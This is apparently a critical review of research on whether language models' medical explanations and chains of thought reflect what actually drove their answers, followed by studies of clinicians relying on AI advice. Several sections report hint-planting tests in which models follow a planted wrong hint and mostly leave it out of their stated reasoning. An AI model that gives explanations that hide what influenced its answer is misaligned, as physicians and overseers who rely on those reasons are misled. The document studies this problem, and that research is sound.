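Bolla and colleagues report that 23.3% of the concepts cited across all six models were causal, though the scores in their table average 25%. Explanations scored 0.212 for right answers and 0.398 for wrong ones. They call this a correctness paradox and suggest that models reach many right answers by shortcuts and then add plausible clinical reasons. If that were so, it would help physicians who want to understand an error, because the reasons given for wrong answers would be nearly twice as likely to be the real ones.

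### How often an answer changes with nothing removed

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so some will change after a removal even if the removal had no effect. To correct for this, researchers would have to ask the unaltered question as often as the altered one and subtract the rate at which answers to the unaltered question change. Neither Bolla and colleagues nor Afolabi and colleagues report such a control.

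Bolla and colleagues did ask each unaltered question ten times for another purpose, which allows a rough comparison:

| Model | Unaltered repeats that departed from the common answer | Removals that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 28% |

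Chance could account for nearly all of OpenBioLLM's score but less than a fifth of MedGemma's. On average, the unaltered repeats differed from the most common answer 12% of the time, which is about half of the average score. This comparison assumes that the models ran with the same degree of randomness in both parts of the study and that their first answer was the most common one. If the first answer was unusual, chance would change it more often.

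Instability can also produce the gap between right and wrong answers. Suppose a model repeats its right answers 95% of the time and its wrong answers, which tend to come from harder questions, 65% of the time. If the researchers removed only irrelevant words, right answers would score 0.05 and wrong answers 0.35. That 30-point gap would exceed the study's 19-point gap without any difference in faithfulness. Bolla and colleagues found that answers that were less consistent over the ten repeats tended to score higher (r = −0.466). They take this to mean that a stable answer may come from a stable shortcut. A simpler reading is that unstable answers change more often no matter which words are removed.

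Redundant evidence has the same effect, because easy questions usually contain several findings that point to the right answer, and removing any one of them doesn't change the answer. The MiniMax model scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. The paper acknowledges that redundant cues can distort the score, but redundancy and chance together leave little support for the claim that reasons are more faithful when the answer is wrong.

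In the same paper, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Bolla and colleagues see this as a sign that models can agree on an answer for different reasons. If so, agreement from a second system is weaker support for the answer. But when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts. Much of the mismatch between models may therefore come from wording, with one list naming a "cleft palate" and the other "dysmorphic features".

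### Comparing many answers instead of one

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, collected 50 responses to each version of a question to account for unstable answers. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 MedQA questions about patients. They also used GPT-4o to list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question, removing one concept at a time.

They measured a concept's effect by how far its removal shifted the whole spread of answers. If P(y) is the share of responses that give answer y to the original question and P′(y) is the share after the removal, the effect is

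the sum over all answers y of P′(y) × log[P′(y) / P(y)].

Suppose the model diagnoses the breathless man with pneumonia in 90% of runs and a clot in 10%. If removing the heading "chest infection pathway" changes this to 40% and 60%, the heading's effect is 0.75. If removing the cough changes it to 88% and 12%, the cough's effect is 0.002. If the model's answers split 60 to 40 both before and after a removal, the measured effect is zero, although many individual answers would differ.

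The researchers then counted how often the explanations implied that each concept had mattered. Their faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the concepts' effects and these rates. It is high if the explanations mention influential concepts often and the others rarely, and negative if they do the reverse. Unlike scores from the simpler ablation tests, it also falls when an explanation leaves out an influential concept.

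GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 0.30. With only 30 questions, the uncertainty is large. Claude's 90% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.59, and the three models' intervals overlap so much that the ranking means little. The scores suggest that explanations carry a little information about what influenced the answer.

One question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. Her mental state on arrival had a larger effect on Claude's answers than any other concept (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. A physician who read these explanations would have a poor idea of which detail to recheck. However, the effect attributed to her mental state may partly come from her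 diagnosis, because the sentence that describes her as alert also calls her anorexic, and the rewriting may have removed both.

Matton and colleagues removed one concept at a time, so redundant findings can still look unimportant. They also report that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. All of these tests used multiple-choice questions. In a differential diagnosis, removing the calf finding might move a clot from first place to third, so a test of whether the answer changed would need a rule for what counts as a change.

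### Planting a hint

For the hint test, Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the same 100 questions. When the hint named a wrong option, ChatGPT chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%, Claude's from 89% to 20% and Gemini's from 87% to 13%. Claude's explanation acknowledged the hint in 51 of the 100 cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

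These effects are far too large to be due to chance, so this test does not share the main weakness of the ablation studies. It also shows that mentioning the wrong hint did not make Claude less likely to follow it, since it did so 80% of the time either way. But the acknowledgement rates are probably too low, because the researchers allowed only two to four sentences of reasoning and used a program to search them for set phrases such as "based on the hint". Hints this blunt also don't appear in patients' charts. The false assertions that Linzmayer and Elhadad added to medical questions were more like an old diagnosis copied forward, and most visible answers didn't mention those either.

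A different cue barely affected the models. Afolabi and colleagues showed them three worked examples whose right answer was always B, and on new questions the models wrongly chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. A very similar arrangement had misled models in 2023.

Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, used more varied hints. They added seven types of hint to 1,804 medical questions, including a user's suggestion, a highlighted option and a supposed clinical guideline. Each type pointed to two different options in turn, and seven models answered every version. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, acknowledged the hint in up to 84% of cases, and GPT-4o in roughly 20% to 30%. Without hints, GPT-4o was more accurate (82.8% versus 78.2%), so choosing between the two on accuracy alone would favor the model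 that disclosed hints less often.

The paper describes the acknowledgement score as covering only cases in which a hint changed the answer, but its printed formula divides by all cases. Under that formula, a model could score 84% only if hints had changed at least 84% of its answers, and QwQ-32B resisted hints better than average, so the reported scores probably cover only changed answers. This ambiguity affects one of the paper's main warnings, that reminding a model of an earlier response rarely changes its answer but makes its reasoning much less open. Under the printed formula, a hint that rarely changes answers would score low however open the model was, and if the score covers only changed answers, it would rest on few cases.

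Telling a system to report every cue it notices may also make it report cues that are not there. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested such an instruction with 11 models on general questions. Without special instructions, the models' reasoning acknowledged planted hints in 20.7% of trials, and a warning that someone was monitoring the reasoning made no significant difference. An instruction to look for hints and report them raised the figure to 100%. However, with the same instruction the models also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none, and in a further experiment it lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points. The false reports may be fewer than this, because the program that detected them searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and could have counted "I notice no hints".

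Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint and whether it had influenced them. In the trials without special instructions, 99.4% of the replies said the model had noticed one. He concludes that models see the hints and choose not to report them, but the replies don't establish this, because the question suggests there was a hint and the model can reread the prompt before it replies. A physician who asks "Did the heading influence you?" and gets a yes learns little unless she knows how often the system also says yes about headings that had no influence.

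### What readers can judge from the text

Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' answers to 30 health questions from a public internet forum. The raters did not know which model had written each answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, the physicians gave ChatGPT 4.03 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. Their scores for completeness differed more, at 4.19, 3.24 and 2.98 in the same order. The laypeople trusted all three about equally, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83. They also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians had rated them more accurate (a correlation of −0.37).

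Medical training helped readers tell better answers from worse ones. The paper presents the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but the physicians rated accuracy, logic, completeness, urgency and possible harm. These criteria concern whether an explanation is correct and plausible. Nobody altered the forum questions to see what produced the answers, and the prompt specified concise advice without unnecessary detail.

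### The dispute over chain of thought

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results for chain of thought. Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning is not enough to explain an answer unless someone has verified it by other means. In their view, faithful reasoning has to affect the answer and include every important cause, though it need not report each internal step. They worry that people already assume written reasoning explains the answer. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and checked the medical ones by hand. Of 35 medical papers, 14 based their methods or safety arguments on the assumption that the written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer.

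In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply to an earlier version of this argument. They say hint tests confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model's calculation is spread over many parts that work at once, so any short account in sentences leaves something out. On general reasoning tasks, they found that much of the reasoning that hint tests had marked as unfaithful was faithful by other measures, more than half of it for some models. When they gave models a larger reasoning budget, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They also showed that a hint can act through the reasoning without appearing in it. The heading "chest infection pathway" would do this if it led the model to write about the fever and leave out the calf.

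This reply weakens the conclusion from Afolabi and colleagues' hint test, which limited the models to four sentences. Their failure to mention the hint does not prove that the reasons they gave had no effect. The omission still harms a physician, whatever it is called, because she needs to know about the heading. Barez and colleagues similarly accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they regard any notable amount of it as dangerous.

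They also discuss a more practical defence of written reasoning. A model might copy a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data and then justify it from the textbook, but a doctor could still use those reasons to verify the diagnosis, much as Fok and Weld argued. This works when the diagnosis is right, but Barez and colleagues warn that when it is wrong, such reasons can hide a systematic fault, because the doctor examines the textbook argument rather than the copying that caused the error.

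### What a physician may infer from the reasons for a wrong answer

Suppose the scan has shown a clot, and the physician rereads the explanation that cited fever, cough and the patch. She can check each statement against the patient and a textbook. But a false statement, such as the claim that clots never cause fever, may not have caused the error, and correcting it may not make the system answer correctly.

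She also cannot infer from the explanation's omission of the swollen calf that the system overlooked it. The system may have used the calf and given it too little weight. The cited findings also don't show that the system relies too heavily on fever in other patients. Matton and colleagues' scores suggest that a concept in the explanation is somewhat more likely to have mattered than one that is missing, so the cited findings are a reasonable place to start investigating.

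If the error seems likely to recur, she or the hospital can run a better test than most of the published ones. They can ask the unaltered question ten times, then ask it ten times without the heading. If the system answers "pneumonia" nine times with the heading and three times without it, chance alone would produce a difference that large in about 2% of such comparisons. If it answers "pneumonia" eight times without the heading, they have no evidence that the heading influenced the answer.

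They should also remove the fever, the cough and the patch together, wherever the record mentions them, since any one of them may be enough for the diagnosis. If the system still answers "pneumonia", the reasons it gave were not necessary for its answer. The answer may then have come from the heading or from the system's general tendency to diagnose pneumonia in breathless patients. They can separate these two explanations by removing the heading as well.

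## Experiments that compare kinds of explanation

An explanation that faithfully reports how a system reached a wrong diagnosis might not help a physician catch the error, while an unfaithful one might. Tests on models alone cannot show which happens more often, because that depends on the reader. Researchers therefore show people a system's answers with different explanations, or with none, and count how many answers they accept. So far, experiments with clinicians have produced conflicting results on whether explanations in words help.

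### A test on Wikipedia questions

*QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment of this sort outside medicine, with a system that finds answers in Wikipedia passages. The explanations mark the sentence that contains the answer and the phrases in the question and the sentence that refer to the same thing. Suppose the question is who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*, and the passage says that Hayao Miyazaki wrote and directed the film and that Diana Wynne Jones wrote the novel. A system that answered "Diana Wynne Jones" would have matched the film in the question to the novel in the passage, and a reader who saw that match could spot the mistake.

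The researchers recruited 354 people with no training for the task and used 100 questions, half of them with wrong answers. They told participants that the system was wrong about half the time. One group saw only the answer highlighted in the passage, another also saw the sentence highlighted, and a third also saw the matching phrases. The researchers highlighted the text by hand to imitate a system that reasoned in this way, so the explanations were faithful by assumption.

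People recognised about 45% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 47% with the sentence, and 50% with the full explanation. All three groups accepted between 90% and 92% of the right answers. Selective reliance therefore rose from about 35 points to 40, and most of that increase came from highlighting the sentence. Despite the warning, participants accepted about 71% of all answers.

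The gain is small even though the participants had the whole passage in front of them and could check a match in seconds, the condition under which Fok and Weld expect explanations to work. A physician seldom has all the evidence for a diagnosis on one page.

### Saliency maps for breathless patients

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., *JAMA*, 2023) tested visual explanations on cases much like the breathless man's. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI advice they received came from an ordinary model and some from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, diagnose heart failure because a patient was obese. Randomly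 selected clinicians also saw a saliency map of the X-ray, which the researchers hoped would expose the bias.

Without advice, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without maps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without maps and 9.1 with them. This difference of about 2 points on biased advice was not statistically significant, and even if it was real, the maps prevented only about a fifth of the drop in accuracy.

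### Text and maps on the same X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* compares text explanations with saliency maps. Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 medical students and doctors, mostly from Britain and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant saw 80 X-rays, each with some information about the patient and one suggested finding, such as "pneumonia", and judged whether the finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present. Participants saw the suggestion alone for 20 X-rays, with a saliency map for 20, with a text explanation for 20, and with both for 20. A decoder trained on radiologists' sentences generated the text explanations.

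The suggestions were right 70% of the time in every condition. The researchers told participants they were using four different AI models, although one classifier made all the suggestions. They also rotated the X-rays so that each appeared equally often in every condition. This design is strong for studying errors because the same wrong advice came with each kind of explanation.

Before the experiment, three radiologists judged whether each suggestion was right and rated explanation correctness from 1 to 7. If a suggestion was wrong, they rated how well the explanation pointed to findings that would have been relevant to it. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median rating, which gives four cells:

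| | Advice wrong | Advice right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation less correct | Revealing | Confusing |
| Explanation more correct | Misleading | Convincing |

The diagnosis of pneumonia is wrong in the breathless man's case. An accurate sentence about the patch at the base of his right lung would be misleading because it supports that diagnosis. A sentence describing a patch in his left lung would be revealing, because the physician can see that the left lung is clear and so has a reason to doubt the system. If another patient really had pneumonia on the right, the accurate sentence would be convincing and the mistaken one about the left lung would be confusing.

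In the experiment, more correct explanations tended to make participants more accurate when the advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Both effects were weaker for text than for maps, which suggests that participants paid less attention to whether the text was correct.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the system's advice was wrong, participants who saw text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw maps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. A loss of 6.2 points on 30% of cases lowers overall accuracy by only 1.9 points, and a gain of 2.7 points on the other 70% would cancel it. Participants who saw text alone agreed with the system 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Text alone resembles the persuasive explanation in the joint-accuracy formula, which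 makes people follow more advice, both correct and wrong.

The effect was largest for misleading explanations. When the text was fairly correct but the advice was wrong, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the system than when they saw no explanation. Text also made them more willing to accept correct advice that came with a poor explanation, and in these cases they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with maps.

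Errors may be easier to notice in maps than in text. When participants correctly rejected wrong advice, they rated maps as more useful the less correct the maps were, but they did not rate text this way. A coloured patch over healthy lung looks wrong at once, while a sentence about "opacity" sounds much like a radiologist's report regardless of where the opacity is.

Text and maps together worked best in the revealing and convincing cells, where accuracy was 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with maps alone. But a hospital cannot show explanations only in those cells, because it would first have to know which advice was right.

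The participants' preferences did not match these results. They gave text alone the best average rank, although slightly more of them put the combination first (40.0% against 38.9%). Maps alone came last. Participants guessed that the AI with maps was about 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that chose an explanation by staff preference would probably choose text. Text took longer to use than the suggestion alone, at 42.8 seconds per X-ray compared with 36.0.

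The 6.2- and 7.3-point differences are relative to the other explanations, so they do not measure the harm of text compared with no explanation. Some of the effects are not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The radiologists who supplied the reference answers agreed only moderately, even after the researchers removed the most disputed X-rays.

### Chain of thought for radiologists

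Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about text in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. The radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, typing each diagnosis in their own words. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The advice came from an early-2024 version of GPT-4.

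The radiologists were randomly assigned to four groups: 24 received no advice, 24 saw a short answer, 23 saw a chain of thought, and 30 saw a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a brief justification. The short answers averaged 63 words and sometimes gave a brief reason or repeated the details of the case.

| | Short answer | List of five | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
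| Model's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no advice | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed right advice | 81.2–90.1% | 75.0–87.7% | 90.8–94.0% |
| Followed wrong advice | 25.0–30.6% | 63.3–80.0% | 30.4% |

(The ranges separate cases by whether the explanation was medically correct. All the wrong diagnoses with a chain of thought had incorrect explanations, so there is only one figure.)

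Radiologists who read a chain of thought were 7.2 points more accurate than those who read the short answer. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2, so the true advantage could be tiny or very large. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the difference was no longer significant at the 5% level. When they instead adjusted for decision time and text length, the advantage shrank to 2.5 points. The second adjustment may be too strict, because length is part of what distinguishes a chain of thought from a short answer.

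Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. This is true compared with the list of five, but the figures do not support it compared with the short answer. Radiologists followed wrong advice 30.4% of the time with a chain of thought. The group sizes and published percentages imply a combined figure of 28.3% for the short answer. For right advice, the combined figures are 92.4% with a chain of thought and 88.9% with the short answer. Selective reliance, the difference between the rates for right and wrong advice, was thus about 62 points with a chain of thought and 61 points with the short answer.

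The chain of thought's 7.2-point advantage over the short answer came from cases in which the model was right. With a chain of thought, the model was right in 80% of cases and the radiologists followed 92.4% of that advice, so they gave the same right diagnosis as the model in 73.9% of all cases. With the short answer, the model was right in 75% of cases and the radiologists followed 88.9% of that advice, which gives 66.7%. The difference accounts for the entire advantage, so cases with wrong advice must have contributed about equally to the two groups' accuracy. About 4.4 of the 7.2 points came from the chain-of-thought prompt giving the right answer in one more case, and 2.8 from radiologists following right advice more often.

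Chain of thought could still have helped participants catch errors, but this experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. The model made only four errors with a chain of thought and five with the short answer, and not all of them were on the same cases. Even if we treat every decision as independent, the true rate of following wrong advice could be anywhere from 10 percentage points lower to 15 points higher with a chain of thought than with the short answer.

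Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for the difference in the model's accuracy in two ways. In one analysis, they adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and the odds of a correct diagnosis by participants were still about 1.7 times as high with a chain of thought as with the short answer. In the other, they kept only cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. Participants' accuracy was then 94.0% with a chain of thought, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer, and chain of thought had no significant advantage. They point out that this analysis removes the cases in which the format mattered most. With accuracy this high, most of the remaining advice was also presumably right, so we can learn little from the analysis about catching errors.

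The model alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists. A radiologist who copied every answer that came with a chain of thought would have been right in 80% of cases, more than the average for the group that read the reasoning. So an explanation that simply made these radiologists more willing to follow the model would have raised their accuracy.

The list of five diagnoses did worst, although physicians are used to working with differential diagnoses and Fok and Weld conjectured that people need to see the case for each alternative when they have to compare several. In the seven cases where the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists mostly gave it anyway, even though the right one was second in three of them.

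Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages people from thinking of others. This could explain why radiologists missed a diagnosis that was not on the list, but not why they passed over one that was on it. The seven errors may also have been more tempting than the four or five in the other groups. In any case, the experiment is a poor test of Fok and Weld's idea, because the brief justifications do not show how well each diagnosis explains the same findings.

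### Primary care physicians and skin conditions

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested physicians who were not specialists in the task in *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Marzyeh Ghassemi, a coauthor, had earlier argued with Oakden-Rayner and Beam that explanations for single patients are a false hope. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, and may differ slightly from the published ones.

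The 153 primary care physicians had been in practice for six years on average. Each looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions, without the patient's history, and entered up to three diagnoses. They received suggestions from an image classifier that was right about 79% of the time. At random, they saw either just the prediction and the classifier's confidence, or those plus a saliency map, a set of similar images, or a text explanation. A separate model, GPT-4V, which is a version of GPT-4 that can read images, wrote the text to justify the classifier's prediction.

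On their own, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, the most of any condition, and the text explanation raised it by 17.7, the least. The difference of 8.1 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.268), and its confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 points better.

If the difference is real, it probably arose when the advice was right, because wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by no more than about 2 points in any condition. The text would then have made them less willing to accept correct suggestions. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their own training, so they catch bad explanations. This could also lead them to reject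 some correct suggestions because the explanations looked poor. But these physicians' own diagnoses were usually wrong, so they were a weak standard for checking the AI's advice.

Xu and colleagues also describe the physicians as resilient to wrong advice, but the results do not establish this. Physicians who are right in 11.5% of cases can lose at most 11.5 percentage points of accuracy, and replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the system's wrong diagnosis does not change their accuracy. The share of wrong advice they followed, f0 in the earlier formula, could therefore have been high or low.

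Their measure of deference has a similar problem. They classed a physician as deferential if she was right only in cases where the AI was right. Each physician saw two or three cases with wrong advice. If she ignored the system and had an 11.5% chance of being right in each case, she would get all of those cases wrong about three times in four, and they would class her as deferential. This may partly explain why they found that deferential physicians were also less accurate on their own.

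Text did help physicians judge when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with text, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could matter in practice, because a physician who realizes she might be wrong can order a biopsy or ask a dermatologist.

The researchers also varied when the physicians saw the advice. Some made a diagnosis before seeing the suggestion, while others saw the suggestion first, gave a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the suggestion hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. But when the advice came first, the share of deferential physicians in the text group rose by 19 points, more than in any other group. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Spitzer and colleagues lean toward showing advice early, citing an experiment with general practitioners and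 simulated patients in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones barely helped. The two results are compatible if early advice has more influence, whether it is right or wrong.

For comparison, 623 laypeople judged whether photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. Text explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. A prediction alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points and lowered it by 14.6. Because the advice was right for 10 of every 12 photographs, text explanations still produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for a prediction alone.

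The laypeople and physicians did very different tasks, which makes their results harder to compare. The laypeople started at 69.7% accuracy, so their accuracy could fall much further. They also chose between only two answers, so rejecting wrong advice guaranteed a right answer. The physicians can be compared more fairly with 320 medical students who did the same task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

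### Why the results disagree

The table adds the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, in which medical students saw GPT-4o's advice with or without clinical reasons.

| Study | Readers | Explanations compared | Wrong advice | Result when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamm and colleagues | 354 untrained people | Highlighted evidence or answer only | 50% | Spotted about 50% of errors, against 45% |
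| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Saliency map or prediction only | Deliberately biased advice in some cases | Accuracy about 2 points higher with maps, not significant |
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 students and non-specialist doctors | Text, saliency map, both or neither | 30% | Accuracy 6.2 points lower with text than with maps, and 7.3 lower than with both |
| Khanna and colleagues | 257 medical students | Text or answer only | 27% | Accuracy 4.9 points lower with text |
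| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | Chain of thought, list or short answer | 20–35% | Followed 30% with chain of thought, 28% with short answer, 63–80% with list |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care physicians | Text, saliency map, similar images or prediction only | About 21% | Accuracy almost unchanged in every condition |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. In the skin experiment, the physicians could rarely find the right diagnosis themselves, so any harm from an explanation would not have shown in the results. Spitzer and colleagues did report how often radiologists followed wrong advice, and on that measure chain of thought was no better than the short answer. The share of advice that was wrong probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because it was similar in the four experiments that gave clinicians or students text.

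Expertise might explain why the results differ. Text did harm among students and non-specialists, while experienced radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with a chain of thought as without one. Specialists know more medicine to check a statement against, so we would expect this pattern if checking matters. But the experiments also differed in their cases, their systems and the form of the answer. Xu and colleagues compared students with physicians on the same task, but their physicians were so rarely right on their own that we can learn little from the comparison about how they handled wrong advice.

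The content of the text probably matters as well. Kayser and colleagues used brief explanations in the style of a radiologist's report, which mostly name something visible and link it to the diagnosis. A chain of thought of about 190 words makes many more claims, which gives the reader more chances to find a mistake. In the radiology experiment, every wrong diagnosis with a chain of thought came with an incorrect explanation, so none of the 23 radiologists who read a chain of thought faced a wrong diagnosis supported by accurate reasons. Kayser and colleagues did test this, and found that text misled people most in that case. The breathless man's physician is in the same situation when she reads that he has a fever, a cough and a patch on his lung.

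## Experiments with deliberately wrong advice, and ways to help physicians notice

Kayser and colleagues had to work with the mistakes that their classifier happened to make. Researchers can instead write the mistakes themselves, so that they know exactly where each one is and can show other physicians the same case without the mistake.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of deliberately wrong advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. One group's suggestions were error-free, while the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the other's. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT,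 and the group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on a combined measure of diagnostic reasoning. The graders did not know which group each physician was in, as the registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, specifies.

The difference between the groups probably combines the harm from flawed suggestions with the benefit from correct ones, and the trial can't separate the two because it had no group without advice. If physicians scored 75 alone, 80 with correct suggestions and 70 with flawed ones, the trial would show a difference of 10 points, although the errors lowered scores by only 5. On the other hand, the errors could hardly affect the three in ten physicians who never consulted ChatGPT. If the whole difference came from the other seven in ten, the effect among them was about 1.4 times the group average. The trial also can't show whether the course on AI made physicians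 more careful, since all of them had taken it.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows more clearly how much wrong advice can mislead specialists. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers made up the suggestions but presented them as the output of a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice. The radiologists had just seen the system give ten correct answers in a row,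 and the suggestions came without reasons, so they could check them only against the image.

### Patients whose recoveries contradicted the system

A physician misled by one wrong answer might still learn from her patients' outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients, one at a time, for an invented disease. The screen showed only an AI system's label for the patient, either highly or "lowly" sensitive to a new drug. The physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

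The labels had no bearing on whether the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Afterwards the physicians rated from 0 to 100 how effective the drug was for each kind of patient.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
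|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Useful drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the labels look true. On average, they treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the other 30. Since treated patients recovered more often, we would expect about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second to recover. A physician who compared only the overall recovery rates would have concluded that the system was right. To find the mistake, she had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients.

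That explanation doesn't work for the useless drug, because the two groups recovered equally often. But a physician who mainly remembered the patients who got better after she treated them would have remembered about 16 with the favourable label and 8 with the other. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians who gave more of the useless drug rated it more highly.

The ratings may exaggerate how badly the physicians misjudged the drug. Vinas and colleagues define the correct rating as the difference the drug makes to recovery. A physician who took "effective" to mean the share of treated patients who recover would have answered 70 throughout, and the ratings for patients labelled highly sensitive are close to that. But she would have had no reason to rate the drug lower for the other patients, so the labels clearly affected the ratings.

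It is less clear whether it mattered that the labels came from an AI, because no group saw the same labels from a human colleague. Physicians who thought the system more reliable did not follow its labels more closely. The task also left out nearly all the information a physician normally has, including the patient's history, an examination and any reason for the label. The researchers recruited participants online and relied on them to state their profession truthfully. But physicians usually get worse feedback on their diagnoses than participants got in this experiment. For example, a physician who scans only the breathless patients whom the system flags for a possible clot will confirm the clots it finds but seldom learn about the ones it misses.

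### Half-way to the system's number

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a real image model's own errors instead of planting them. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first without the model and then, at least two weeks later, with its estimate in view. The experts judged half the images under time pressure. The model was very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

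Overall, the model improved the experts' estimates. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right without the model was wrong after seeing its wrong estimate. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA test. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates further off.

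The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the model was right and could not have misled anyone. If every expert completed every image, it comes to about 39 of 560 estimates. If the expert had been right and the model wrong in, say, 140 of those 560, experts would have been misled in 28% of the cases where they could have been. The 7% may also overstate the model's influence, because experts who repeat such an estimate after two weeks will sometimes cross the 25% line without any advice. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without the model to show how often this happens.

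Because the answers were numbers, Rosbach and colleagues could also measure anchoring, the pull of a number on a person's own estimate. If I is the expert's first estimate, A the model's and F the final one, then

F = (1 − w)I + wA,

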